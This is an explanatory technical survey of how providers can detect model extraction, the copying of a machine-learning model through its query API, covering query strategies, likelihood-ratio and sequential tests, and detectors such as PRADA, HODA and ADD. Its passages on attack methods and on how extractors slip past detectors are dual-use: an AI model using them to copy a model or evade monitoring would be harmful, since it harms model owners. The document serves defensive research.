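# Detecting model extraction from the sequence of a user's queries

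## What is model extraction, and what does the provider see of it?

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model through queries alone. The copier sends the model inputs, collects its outputs, and trains a second model to reproduce them. The original model's parameters and training data never leave the owner's servers.

Model extraction usually happens through a prediction API, a web interface through which customers send inputs to a company's model and get its outputs back, generally for a fee per query. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, trained simple models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then copied them through the query interface with between 650 and 4,013 queries each. Every copy agreed with its original on all the inputs they tested. The model under attack is called the victim model, the copy is the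 surrogate, and whoever builds the copy is the extractor. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, list a dozen other names for the surrogate, including "substitute", "knockoff" and "student model". An extractor may want to stop paying for queries, to learn something about the private training data, or to study a spam or fraud filter so as to evade it.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. It is a legitimate technique that AI companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Distillation through an API without the owner's permission is a form of model extraction. Someone extracting a language model may want only some of its abilities, such as coding, and its written-out reasoning is worth collecting as well as its final answers.

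Model extraction is a current threat. In September 2026 alone, two accounts of organised campaigns against American language models appeared: NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Watermarks are output patterns that an owner plants in a model so that a copy will inherit them, and fingerprints are comparisons of a suspect model's outputs with the original's. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2025) object in *ATOM* that both take effect only once a copy exists.

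### Copying a sentiment classifier

Suppose an API takes a sentence and returns the probability that its sentiment is positive. An extractor with no labelled data sends it sentences from Wikipedia one by one and records each answer. The API rates one sentence with no evident sentiment as 98.59% positive. It hardly matters whether that answer is sensible, because the extractor wants a surrogate model that gives the same answer. The extractor then trains the surrogate on the recorded sentences and answers in the ordinary way.

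Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) ran this experiment in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*. Their victim model was BERT, a publicly available language model, further trained to classify sentiment, and their surrogate started from the same public BERT. They sent 67,349 queries, which would have cost $62.35 at commercial rates. The victim model classified 93.1% of the test sentences correctly and the surrogate 91.4%. When the victim model returned only "positive" or "negative", without probabilities, the surrogate's accuracy was just 0.1 percentage points lower.

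Accuracy is only one way to judge a copy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate it from fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the victim model, right or wrong. If V(x) and S(x) are the labels that the victim model and the surrogate give to an input x, then

fidelity = Pr[S(x) = V(x)],

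with x drawn from whatever inputs the extractor cares about. In the sentiment experiment fidelity was 94.9%, higher than the surrogate's accuracy. A little arithmetic explains why. The two models disagreed on 5.1% of the sentences, and since there are only two labels, exactly one of them was right each time. To produce an accuracy gap of 1.7 points, the victim model must have been right on 3.4% and the surrogate on 1.7%. The victim model was wrong on 6.9% of all sentences, so the surrogate repeated its mistake on 5.2%, about three quarters of its errors.

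### Three ways of choosing queries

The provider sees different queries depending on how the extractor picks them. The simplest method is to send a fixed dataset, as in the Wikipedia example. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still treats this as a standard attack. The data does not have to match the victim model's task. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes an extractor who sends a sample of ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, without knowing what the victim model is for.

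A poor match does lower the copy's accuracy, though. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, tried to copy a model that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 95.5% accuracy. Queries from a closely related photograph collection gave a copy with 93.5% accuracy, pictures of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits gave 37.2%. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) attributes most of the success reported in the literature to data that the extractor already holds. If that is right, detection is harder, because the data that make the best copy are probably also the data that look most like ordinary customers' queries.

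An extractor without suitable data can make inputs up. Krishna and colleagues also queried their sentiment model with random strings of words, and the surrogate still reached 90.1% accuracy and 92.8% fidelity. This is some evidence against the view that extraction depends mostly on existing data, although the surrogate had already learned a good deal of English from BERT's original training. On the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the surrogate trained with random strings reached 76.3% accuracy, compared with the victim model's 85.8%.

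The third way is active learning, in which the attacker uses earlier answers to choose the next query. It is named after a branch of machine learning that tries to reduce labelling by choosing which examples to label. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) argue that extraction is very nearly the same problem, with the victim model supplying the labels instead of a person. They define a query strategy as an algorithm that chooses query i based on the answers to the previous i − 1 queries.

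Their simplest example is a model that labels numbers on a line, "−" below a secret threshold and "+" at or above it. If the line runs from 0 to 1, the extractor first queries 0.5. If the answer is "+", the threshold is at or below 0.5 and the next query is 0.25; if the answer is "−", the next query is 0.75. Each answer halves the interval that can contain the threshold, so reaching an error of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) queries, while randomly drawn points take on the order of 1/ε. For an error of one in a thousand, that is ten queries instead of roughly a thousand. When every query costs money, needing fewer makes extraction cheaper. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed nine cents' worth of Amazon queries to copy most of the linear classifiers they tried.

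A thought experiment brings out the difference that matters for detection. Put another model behind the API and let the extractor start again, with the same data and the same random numbers. A fixed list of Wikipedia sentences arrives exactly as before, and so do the random word strings. The binary search takes a different course as soon as one answer differs. In symbols, with q for queries, y for answers and r for the extractor's random numbers, the active learner's next query is

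q_t = s(q_1, y_1, …, q_{t−1}, y_{t−1}, r),

while the queries of someone who works through a prepared list depend only on t and r. An active learner cannot avoid this dependence altogether, because a strategy that ignored the answers would lose the savings that come from using them.

Queries prepared in advance may not show such dependence, but they can look unusual in other ways. Seventy thousand encyclopaedia sentences are unusual input for a service that most customers use to sort product reviews. If a user sends an image dataset in file order, the service may receive all the pictures of one kind of bird before any of the next.

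Real attacks also mix the three categories. In Truong and colleagues' method, a neural network called a generator produces synthetic images. The extractor keeps training it on the victim model's answers, so that it produces images on which the victim model and the surrogate disagree. Because the queries depend on earlier answers, a detector should group this extractor with the active learners. The method needed 2 million queries to reach 99% of the victim model's accuracy on house numbers, and 20 million to reach 92% on the ten-class photographs. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) starts from a fixed pool of images, but in one variant a learning algorithm uses the victim model's answers to choose which image to send next.

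### What the provider can judge

The provider has the queries, its own answers, the time of each, and the account they came from. It does not see the surrogate or what a customer does with the answers. From these records it can judge a single query, the pool of one user's queries regardless of order, or the user's query history, meaning all queries from the account up to a given moment in the order they arrived.

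In a binary search for a threshold at 0.6, the queries run 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625, 0.594. No single query is unusual. Ignoring their order, the queries cluster around 0.6, which is odd if ordinary users ask about numbers from the whole range. Only the order shows that each step is half as long as the last and that its direction depends on the answer just given.

A provider can start by screening each query alone, which requires no record of the user, but an extractor's queries can look innocent individually. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Many honest customers write prompts like that. Anthropic grew suspicious because variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. This evidence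 came from pooling the queries and didn't depend on their order.

The task can be put formally, and Cheng and colleagues do so for their detector, which protects models that classify the nodes of a network. Write the history of user i up to time T as

Q_{i,T} = (q_{i,1}, q_{i,2}, …, q_{i,T}),

where T simply counts the user's queries. A detector is a function Z that turns this history into a verdict,

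Z(Q_{i,T}) = 1 for "extractor", or 0 for "ordinary user".

The provider knows its model's answers, so Z can use them too. The three units of judgement correspond to three restrictions on Z, from tightest to loosest. Per-query screening applies some test g to each query separately and might flag the user as soon as g(q_{i,t}) = 1 for any t. An order-free detector can combine the queries in any way that gives the same result for every ordering of the history. A sequence detector can also use the order. It could in principle compute anything an order-free detector can, so the practical question is whether using the order improves detection enough to justify a more complicated model.

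The time T matters as much as the verdict. In the sentiment experiment, a tenth of the queries, fewer than 7,000, gave Krishna and colleagues a surrogate with 89.6% accuracy, against 91.4% for the full set. A detector that reaches the right verdict only after the user has sent the whole dataset therefore protects very little. Oliynyk and colleagues note that detection in general does not protect a model by itself, since the provider still has to block the account, slow it down or make the answers it receives less useful.

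### Measuring a detector

Cheng and colleagues define the best detector as the one with the highest expected share of correct verdicts. That is a reasonable target when extractors and ordinary users are about equally common. On most services extractors are presumably rare, and then it misleads. Take an invented service with 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to extractors:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
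|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Extractors | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Ordinary users | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

This detector gives the right verdict on 97.8% of accounts. A detector that never flags anyone would score 99%.

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of extractors that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary users that it flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged users who are extractors, here 80 out of 278, or 29%. So even with a false-positive rate of only 2%, most of the users this detector flags are ordinary users.

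The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low whenever either of them is low. Here it is 0.42. But F1 depends heavily on the share of users who are extractors. On 100 extractors and 100 ordinary users, the same detector, with the same two error rates, would flag 80 extractors and 2 ordinary users. Precision would rise to 98% and F1 to 0.88. An F1 score from a test set with many extractors is therefore a poor guide to precision on a service with few.

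Most detectors give each account a score and flag every account above some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off flags more extractors but also more ordinary users. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen extractor scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary user, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Unlike F1, AUC does not depend on how common extractors are, but it averages over cut-offs that no provider would use. On a service with a million ordinary customers, a false-positive rate of 2% means 20,000 wrongful flags. Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different numbers of extractors at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

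## Why can a history reveal what no single query does?

A query history can help a provider detect extraction in three ways, which are easy to confuse. Weak clues from many queries can add up to strong evidence. The queries can look odd as a set even though each one looks normal. They can also arrive in an order that ordinary users rarely produce. Only order calls for a sequence detector, so it helps to know how much each of the three can contribute.

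One quantity measures all of them. Let P₁(q_1, …, q_T) be the probability that an extractor sends a particular history, and P₀(q_1, …, q_T) the probability that an ordinary user sends it. Their quotient is the likelihood ratio,

Λ_T = P₁(q_1, …, q_T) / P₀(q_1, …, q_T).

If Λ_T = 20, an extractor is 20 times as likely as an ordinary user to produce that history. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a detector that flags every history with a ratio above some cut-off catches at least as many extractors as any other detector with the same false-positive rate. No provider knows P₁ and P₀ exactly, but the ratio limits how well any detector can perform.

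### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose for now that a user's queries are independent of one another. The likelihood ratio of a history is then the product of the likelihood ratios of its individual queries, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) found that 1.48% of ordinary queries in a public log of chatbot conversations were about mathematics, the region an extractor would want in that experiment. An extractor who raised this share to 5% would be 3.4 times as likely as an ordinary user to send a maths question. Each maths question would therefore add about 1.22 to ln Λ, and every other question would subtract 0.036. No provider would block someone over a single maths question, but ln Λ would grow by an average of 0.026 per query. At that rate, Λ would reach 1,000 after about 263 queries.

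This average gain is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Braverman and Przytycki (2011), in *Information Theory in Computer Science*, define it as

D(P₁‖P₀) = Σ_x P₁(x) ln(P₁(x)/P₀(x)),

and prove that it is never negative. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

The calculation treats every ordinary user as average, which is a serious simplification. A student who asks only about mathematics would exceed a ratio of 1,000 on the sixth question.

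*D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much a few extra queries can help a detector. Its experiments protected a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Ordinary users sent photographs from the model's training data, and the extractor sent photographs from a related collection with different classes. Each detector's cut-off let 95% of ordinary queries pass. A detector that judged each image by the model's confidence in its answer let through 34% of the extractor's queries, while one that judged the account's latest 16 queries together let through 0.03%. The second detector's score depends on the averages and spread of the image embeddings in the window, so the improvement does not come from the order of the queries.

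More queries help some scores more than others. On a harder model with 100 classes, a simpler version of the same score still produced heavily overlapping values for ordinary users and extractors, even with 512 queries in the window.

### The shape of the pool

A history can also contain evidence that is in none of its individual queries. Suppose a service answers questions about 1,000 products. Ordinary users ask about products at random and sometimes repeat one, while an extractor asks about every product exactly once, in random order. In both cases, any single query is equally likely to concern any product, so a detector that scores each query separately can't distinguish the extractor from ordinary users, even if it adds up the scores.

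After 100 queries, though, the extractor has not repeated a product. An ordinary user gets that far without a repeat only 0.6% of the time. A rule that flags users with no repeats in 100 queries would therefore catch every extractor, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. The order of the queries would not change the result.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare pools of text queries by measuring pairwise similarity among the incoming queries, among ordinary queries, and between the two groups. On windows of 1,500 queries, their method caught every window that came entirely from an extractor and flagged 0.3% of ordinary windows. A rival method that scored each query's distance from ordinary traffic and then combined the scores also caught every extractor, but flagged 14.2% of ordinary windows. The extractors' texts mostly came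 from different datasets than the ordinary users' texts, so single queries also carried some evidence. The comparison favours looking at the whole distribution, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the distribution's shape alone.

### What the order adds

To see where order comes in, write the probability of a history as a product: the probability of the first query, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the extractor's histories gives the chain rule for relative entropy. Braverman and Przytycki prove it for two variables, and repeating the step gives it for a whole history:

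D(P₁‖P₀) = Σ_t D( P₁(q_t | q_1, …, q_{t−1}) ‖ P₀(q_t | q_1, …, q_{t−1}) ).

Each term measures how differently an extractor and an ordinary user would continue from the same past, averaged over the pasts that extractors produce.

Now let the extractor match ordinary users query by query, so that P₁(q_t) = P₀(q_t) at every position t. Whatever test g a provider applies to single queries,

Pr₁[g(q_t) = 1] = Pr₀[g(q_t) = 1].

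The test flags the extractor's queries exactly as often as everyone else's, no matter how many queries came before. Adding up single-query evidence doesn't help, because each likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. But the terms in the chain rule are conditional on the past, and they can be positive at every step. In the product example, they are positive because the extractor avoids whatever it has already asked about. The provider can recover all the evidence from the pool in that example, but not in the next one.

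#### Two topics

Suppose queries fall into two topics, A and B, and everyone uses each topic half the time. Ordinary users tend to pursue a subject, so their next query stays on the same topic with probability 0.8, while an extractor's does so with probability 0.5. The first query gives no evidence about which kind of user sent it. After that, each switch of topic multiplies Λ by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each query that stays on the same topic multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

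The history A B A A B B A B A B has seven switches and two stays, so Λ = 2.5⁷ × 0.625² ≈ 238. The same ten queries in the order A A A A A B B B B B have one switch and eight stays, so Λ ≈ 0.06. A detector that ignores order has to treat these two users alike, although the first history is strong evidence of extraction and the second is evidence against it.

While an extractor is sending queries, half the steps are switches, so the average gain per step is

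0.5 ln 2.5 + 0.5 ln 0.625 ≈ 0.223 nats.

The number of A's alone differs between the two groups only in how much it varies, because both average T/2 after T queries. The extractor's choices are independent, like coin tosses, so the variance is T/4. An ordinary user's queries come in runs, which makes lopsided totals more common. The correlation between topics k steps apart is 0.6^k, and the sum of these correlations multiplies the variance by (1 + 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 4 in a long history. After 10,000 queries, the standard deviation is 50 for extractors and about 100 for ordinary users.

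Both counts are close to normally distributed by then. The relative entropy between two normal distributions with the same mean and a variance ratio of 4 is

½(1/4 − 1 + ln 4) ≈ 0.32 nats.

This formula no longer depends on T. A longer history widens both distributions in proportion, so they remain as hard to tell apart as before.

| Average evidence against an extractor, in nats | 32 queries | 1,000 queries |
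|---|---:|---:|
| Topics judged one by one | 0 | 0 |
| Number of A's | about 0.30 | about 0.32 |
| Topics in order | 6.9 | 223 |

In practice, 0.32 nats is very little evidence. Even the most suspicious count, an exact half, is only about twice as likely from an extractor as from an ordinary user. If the provider accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it will catch at most about 0.2% of extractors this way.

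A detector can benefit from the history without storing all of it. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, show that a summary of the data preserves all the relative entropy exactly when it is sufficient, meaning that, given the summary, the remaining details have the same distribution under both hypotheses. Here the number of switches and the length of the history are sufficient, so the provider needs to remember only these two totals and the latest topic.

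The distinction between using order and ignoring it is also less sharp than the table suggests. A provider that recorded the running count of A's after every query could recover the full order. Even counting in separate windows of two queries recovers some of it, since a count of one A means that the user switched topics. Each window supplies at least 0.223 nats, about half of what the full order gives. A rule that closes an account at its first query on topic B also has some memory. After five queries, it would have closed 97% of extractors' accounts, but also 80% of ordinary ones.

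### Deciding early

A provider wants to act as soon as it has enough evidence, but repeating a fixed-length test after every query would keep raising the chance of a false alarm. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test to handle such cases. After each query, the provider updates the likelihood ratio Λ. It flags the user if Λ reaches an upper threshold, clears the user if Λ falls to a lower one, and otherwise waits for another query. If α is the acceptable false-positive rate and β is the acceptable share of missed extractors, the upper threshold is roughly (1 − β)/α and the lower is roughly β/(1 − α).

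In the two-topic example with α = 0.001 and β = 0.05, Wald's test needs about 29 steps on average to decide about an extractor and about 15 for an ordinary user, according to the approximations in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*. A comparable fixed-length test that flags anyone with 20 or more switches in 50 steps catches 94% of extractors, with a false-positive rate of 0.09%. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that among all tests with the same error rates, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average.

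Clearing a user for good makes little sense on a live service, though, since an account that looks ordinary today can start extracting tomorrow. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) describes a one-sided version that never clears anyone and raises an alarm as soon as Λ ≥ 1/α. Its false-positive rate is at most α over the whole life of an account. This is because an ordinary user is at most α times as likely as an extractor to produce any given history that triggers an alarm. The extractor's probabilities for these histories add up to at most 1, so the ordinary user's add up to at most α.

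The average time to an alarm is about ln(1/α) divided by the relative entropy per step. For α = 0.001 this is

ln(1000)/0.223 ≈ 31 steps.

Since Λ usually overshoots the threshold, the real average is a step or two higher. Agrawal and colleagues prove that no test can average fewer steps than this quotient if it keeps to the same false-positive rate and eventually catches every extractor. Their theorem assumes independent observations, and it applies here because the switches and stays are independent of one another, even though an ordinary user's topics are not.

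The average wait grows logarithmically as the false-positive rate falls, so lowering that rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the wait, to 62 steps. If 1 account in 100 belongs to an extractor, a likelihood ratio of exactly 1,000 makes the odds about ten to one that the flagged user is an extractor.

The one-sided test is slow to catch patient extractors. Each step of ordinary behaviour lowers ln Λ by 0.193 on average, so if someone behaves normally for 1,000 steps and then starts extracting, the alarm takes about 900 more steps to sound. Resetting Λ to 1 whenever it falls below 1 solves this problem, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee, and every ordinary account will raise a false alarm if it stays active long enough.

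### When the order does not help

If attackers and ordinary users each choose their queries independently from a fixed distribution, the order of the queries doesn't help distinguish the two groups. The probability of a history is then the product of its single-query probabilities, which shuffling doesn't change. Polyanskiy and Wu give the example of coin flips, where the number of heads contains everything the sequence reveals about the coin's bias.

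Only one group needs to show dependence, however. In the two-topic example, only the ordinary users do. The extractor's topics are as random as those of a shuffled dataset, and this randomness distinguishes the extractor from ordinary users. So a sequence detector can in principle catch someone who prepared every query in advance, as well as an active learner whose queries respond to earlier answers.

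The figure of 31 steps also assumes that the provider knows how extractors behave. Suppose it expects them to switch topics 80% of the time, but they actually switch 50% of the time. Each switch multiplies the provider's ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each stay multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The extractor does both equally often, so these factors cancel on average. The history still contains the evidence, but a test built for an 80% switching rate doesn't pick it up.

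Ordinary users also differ from one another. Agrawal and colleagues show that when a test must keep false alarms low for a whole family of ordinary behaviours, its detection speed depends on the smallest relative entropy, which is measured against the ordinary behaviour most like the extractor's. If some ordinary users stay on topic only 60% of the time, the evidence falls from 0.223 to 0.020 nats per step, and the average wait for detection rises from 31 steps to about 338.

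When that distance shrinks to zero, waiting no longer helps. Suppose a share π of ordinary users produce histories with exactly the same distribution as the extractor's. Any detector must flag these users as often as it flags extractors. Its overall false-positive rate α is then at least π times its true-positive rate, so

true-positive rate ≤ α/π.

If 5% of ordinary users behave like the extractor (π) and the false-positive rate (α) is 0.1%, no detector can catch more than 2% of extractors. If every ordinary user behaves like the extractor, the true-positive rate cannot exceed the false-positive rate, so the detector is no better than flagging users at random. Khilar proves the corresponding bound for groups of accounts.

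An extractor could come close to such a match by reselling access to the model, forwarding real customers' questions and keeping the answers. Khilar did not simulate this case but suggests that the reseller might still stand out if one account interleaves many customers' sessions. In the two-topic example, mixing many ordinary users' queries would lower the chance of staying on a topic from 0.8 towards 0.5, making the reseller's account look just like the extractor that the ordered test detects in about 31 steps.

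## How far do detectors get that pool a user's queries but make little use of order?

Early work on detection estimated how much of the model a user could have copied so far. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, did this for decision trees, which classify an input through a chain of yes-or-no questions ending in a "leaf" with a class label. Their monitor trains its own tree on each user's queries and the model's answers. It then runs a validation set from the model's owner through this tree and measures how well the leaves sort the examples by class.

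The measure is based on entropy, H(S) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the share of examples in S that belong to class i. Entropy is zero when all the examples belong to one class. If the tree T divides S into leaves S_l, its information gain is

IG(S, T) = H(S) − Σ_l (|S_l| / |S|) H(S_l).

The user's "extraction status" is this gain as a percentage of the victim model's gain. Suppose the validation set contains two classes in equal numbers, so its entropy is 1 bit. If the user's tree splits the set into two equal leaves, each 90% pure, the remaining entropy is 0.47 bits and the gain is 0.53 bits. If the victim model separates the classes perfectly, its gain is 1 bit and the extraction status is 53%.

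A second version of the monitor needs less storage because it keeps only the smallest box that contains the user's queries in each leaf of the victim model. It then estimates how much of the input space these boxes cover. In one experiment with simulated extractors, the status was 28% for a single account and 69% for five accounts combined, after 1,000 queries from each account. In both versions, the order of the queries doesn't affect the result.

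A legitimate customer who asks varied questions can also reach a high status. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) object in *PRADA* that the false-positive rate of this approach is unknown and might be high for that reason.

### Distances between queries

Juuti and colleagues based their detector, PRADA, on the distances between queries. It works best against extractors who start from a few real images and repeatedly make small alterations to learn where the victim model changes its answer. These extractors control the size of each alteration, so many of their queries lie at the same few distances from earlier ones. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between ordinary users' queries to roughly follow a normal distribution, as distances between random points in a bounded space do.

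For each new query x_i, PRADA finds the closest stored query among those that came earlier and received the same label:

d_i = min ‖x_i − x_j‖, over stored j < i with the same label.

To save memory, PRADA stores only queries that are not too close to the ones it already has. Once an account has produced more than 100 distances, PRADA drops any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W on the rest. W is close to 1 for normally distributed values and lower for others. PRADA flags the account as an extractor if W falls below a threshold δ.

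This makes PRADA partly dependent on order. Queries at 0, 1 and 10 on a line produce distances of 1 and 9 if they arrive in that order, but 10 and 1 if they arrive as 0, 10, 1. The order of the distances themselves doesn't affect W.

PRADA detected two attacks of this kind on a handwritten-digit classifier after 120 to 140 queries, with no false alarms. The extractors had begun sending altered images only after their first 100 queries. An extractor who began with 5,000 random inputs was not detected until query 5,560, when the surrogate was still poor.

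Detection was harder on traffic signs. The paper's abstract reports that PRADA detects all earlier attacks with no false positives, but at the threshold that produced no false alarms on traffic signs, it missed one of the new attacks that Juuti and colleagues had designed. That attack altered the images in large steps, and the resulting distances happened to look normal. A stricter threshold caught it after 440 queries but also raised many false alarms on a simulated self-driving car, whose ordinary queries were closely related because it photographed each sign 30 times while approaching it.

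Juuti and colleagues measured false-positive rates per chunk of 50 queries rather than per customer. At an intermediate threshold, PRADA raised an alarm in 0.6% of ordinary chunks. Each simulated customer sent 6,000 queries, or 120 chunks, so the average customer would have had false alarms in about 0.7 chunks.

PRADA is weakest against extractors who send unaltered images. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, tested it on a model that sorts photographs into ten classes. After 500 queries, it detected 94% to 97% of extractors who altered images, but only 2% to 4% of those who sent photographs from other public collections. Mei and colleagues attribute the difference to PRADA's premise, which suits attacks that mix real images with synthetic ones. The distances between photographs in a collection can look normal even when the sender is an extractor.

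SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, uses a neural network trained to recognise similar images to count the pairs of very similar images within an account. The order of the queries does not affect the count. According to Liu and colleagues, SEAT originally flagged fewer than 0.05% of ordinary accounts across 13 sets of images. But Sadeghzadeh and colleagues point out that SEAT, like PRADA, can miss someone who sends 50,000 different photographs, because few pairs of them are similar.

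### Comparing a user's pool with ordinary data

Another way to detect these extractors is to compare their queries with data that the provider considers normal. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) does this with VarDetect, which keeps each account's latest 100 images. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, turns each image into 32 numbers. Pal and colleagues trained it to place the victim model's training images in one region and noisy versions of them in another, so they needed no examples of real attacks. VarDetect raises an alarm when an account's images, as a group, lie too far from the training images.

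Pal and colleagues did not flag individual images because ordinary users occasionally send strange ones, and an alarm for each would overwhelm a security team. They also reasoned that a single outlier does little to help anyone copy a model.

They then blocked extractors at the first alarm and measured the accuracy of the resulting surrogates. An extractor with 100,000 natural photographs could copy a traffic-sign model to 94% accuracy without the defence, but only to 7% with it. On a model that recognises clothing, an extractor who altered real images still reached 75.5%, down from 84.7%, because the alarm came too late.

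A smaller set of queries was also harder to judge than Pal and colleagues' results suggest. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested VarDetect on the ten-class photograph model, with a threshold that kept false positives near 0.1%. Among extractors who used a related photograph collection, it caught under 1% after 100 queries and 74% after 500.

For HODA, their own detector, the provider saves copies of the victim model at several stages of training and runs each query through all of them. An image is easy if even the early copies give it the final label, and hard if the label keeps changing until late, so the provider doesn't need to know the correct label. For example, if five copies answer "cat, dog, dog, dog, dog", the label settles at the second copy, and the hardness is 1, counting from zero.

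HODA counts how many of a user's images have each degree of hardness and compares this histogram with a typical one for ordinary images. The distance between them is 1 minus their correlation. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues set the threshold at the largest distance produced by any of 40,000 sampled sequences of ordinary images. With 11 saved copies and 100 queries per user, HODA detected every simulated extractor in four kinds of attack on two models trained on photographs, and it flagged 0.02% of ordinary users.

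This result is strong evidence that pooling can work quickly. An image's hardness depends on that image alone, so HODA just accumulates evidence from single queries. It worked quickly because this evidence was plentiful, as the simulated ordinary users sent images from the victim model's own test set and the extractors sent other images. The method stores 11 numbers per user but multiplies the work of answering each query by 11.

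#### Account-aware discrepancy

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, reject per-query screening because some ordinary users' images are less like the training data than some of an extractor's images. Any cut-off on individual images therefore either raises false alarms or misses extraction queries. Detectors that learn from known attacks also need good examples, which are hard to collect and may not cover new attacks.

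Their detector, ADD, keeps a sliding window of the latest embeddings from each account and groups them by the class that the victim model assigned. For each class c, it compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the account's embeddings (a) with those of the training data (r):

d_c = ‖μ_r − μ_a‖² + tr[Σ_r + Σ_a − 2(Σ_r Σ_a)^{1/2}].

This is the squared Fréchet distance between two normal distributions. In one dimension it reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the training data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the account's queries have mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The account's score is the average of these distances over classes, weighted by how many of its N queries fall in each class:

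score = Σ_c (N_c / N) d_c.

Comparing class by class matters when a customer is interested in only a few classes, because a pool containing only pictures of ships is unusual overall but ordinary for that class. Mei and colleagues simulated such customers with photographs from a different source than the training data, limited to three of the model's ten classes. With windows of 16 queries and a cut-off that let 95% of these customers' queries pass, ADD let through 1.8% of the extractor's. Extraction was harder to detect on the 100-class model, as in the earlier comparison of simpler scores. Even with windows of 256 and ordinary queries from the model's own test set, a cut-off that passed 95% of the ordinary queries also passed 11% of the extractor's.

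An imperfect detector can still ruin an extractor's copy of a model. When the provider answered flagged queries with random labels, the copy of the ten-class model fell from 87.1% accuracy to 10.3%, about as good as guessing. Across five victim models, accuracy for ordinary users fell by at most 0.09 percentage points.

All this depends on what Mei and colleagues call their fundamental assumption, that ordinary queries are, overall, more similar to the training data than an extractor's are. They argue that someone with plenty of suitable data would not need to steal the model. That argument is weaker for large language models, because an extractor may have millions of realistic prompts and still want the victim model's answers, since good answers are more expensive to get than prompts.

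### A test for text: maximum mean discrepancy

Liu and colleagues apply the same kind of comparison to text. They use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the statistic VarDetect used for images. But they use an existing sentence-embedding model instead of training a special autoencoder, and they test what happens when extraction queries make up only a small part of the traffic.

MMD needs a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two embeddings. Liu and colleagues use

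k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. They start from a typical distance between ordinary queries and average four kernels, with widths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times that base.

Let X be a batch of m ordinary queries and Y a window of n incoming ones. The squared discrepancy is

MMD²(X, Y) = 1/(m(m−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + 1/(n(n−1)) Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) − 2/(mn) Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, y_j).

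The measure is the sum of the average similarities within the two groups, minus twice the average similarity between them. Suppose pairs of ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.30. If a new window is also ordinary, all three averages are about 0.30, and the result is about 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. If the window comes from an extractor who asks about one narrow subject, its internal similarity might be 0.50 and its similarity to ordinary traffic 0.25, so the result is 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30.

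#### Calibration without attack data

The provider usually has no labelled attacks from which to set a threshold, so Liu and colleagues set it from ordinary queries. They put 80% of these queries in a reference pool and hold out the other 20% to measure false positives. They then draw two batches from the reference pool, calculate the discrepancy between them, and repeat this 1,000 times. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these discrepancies. A new window's score is its average discrepancy from 20 reference batches, and the test flags the window if its score exceeds the threshold.

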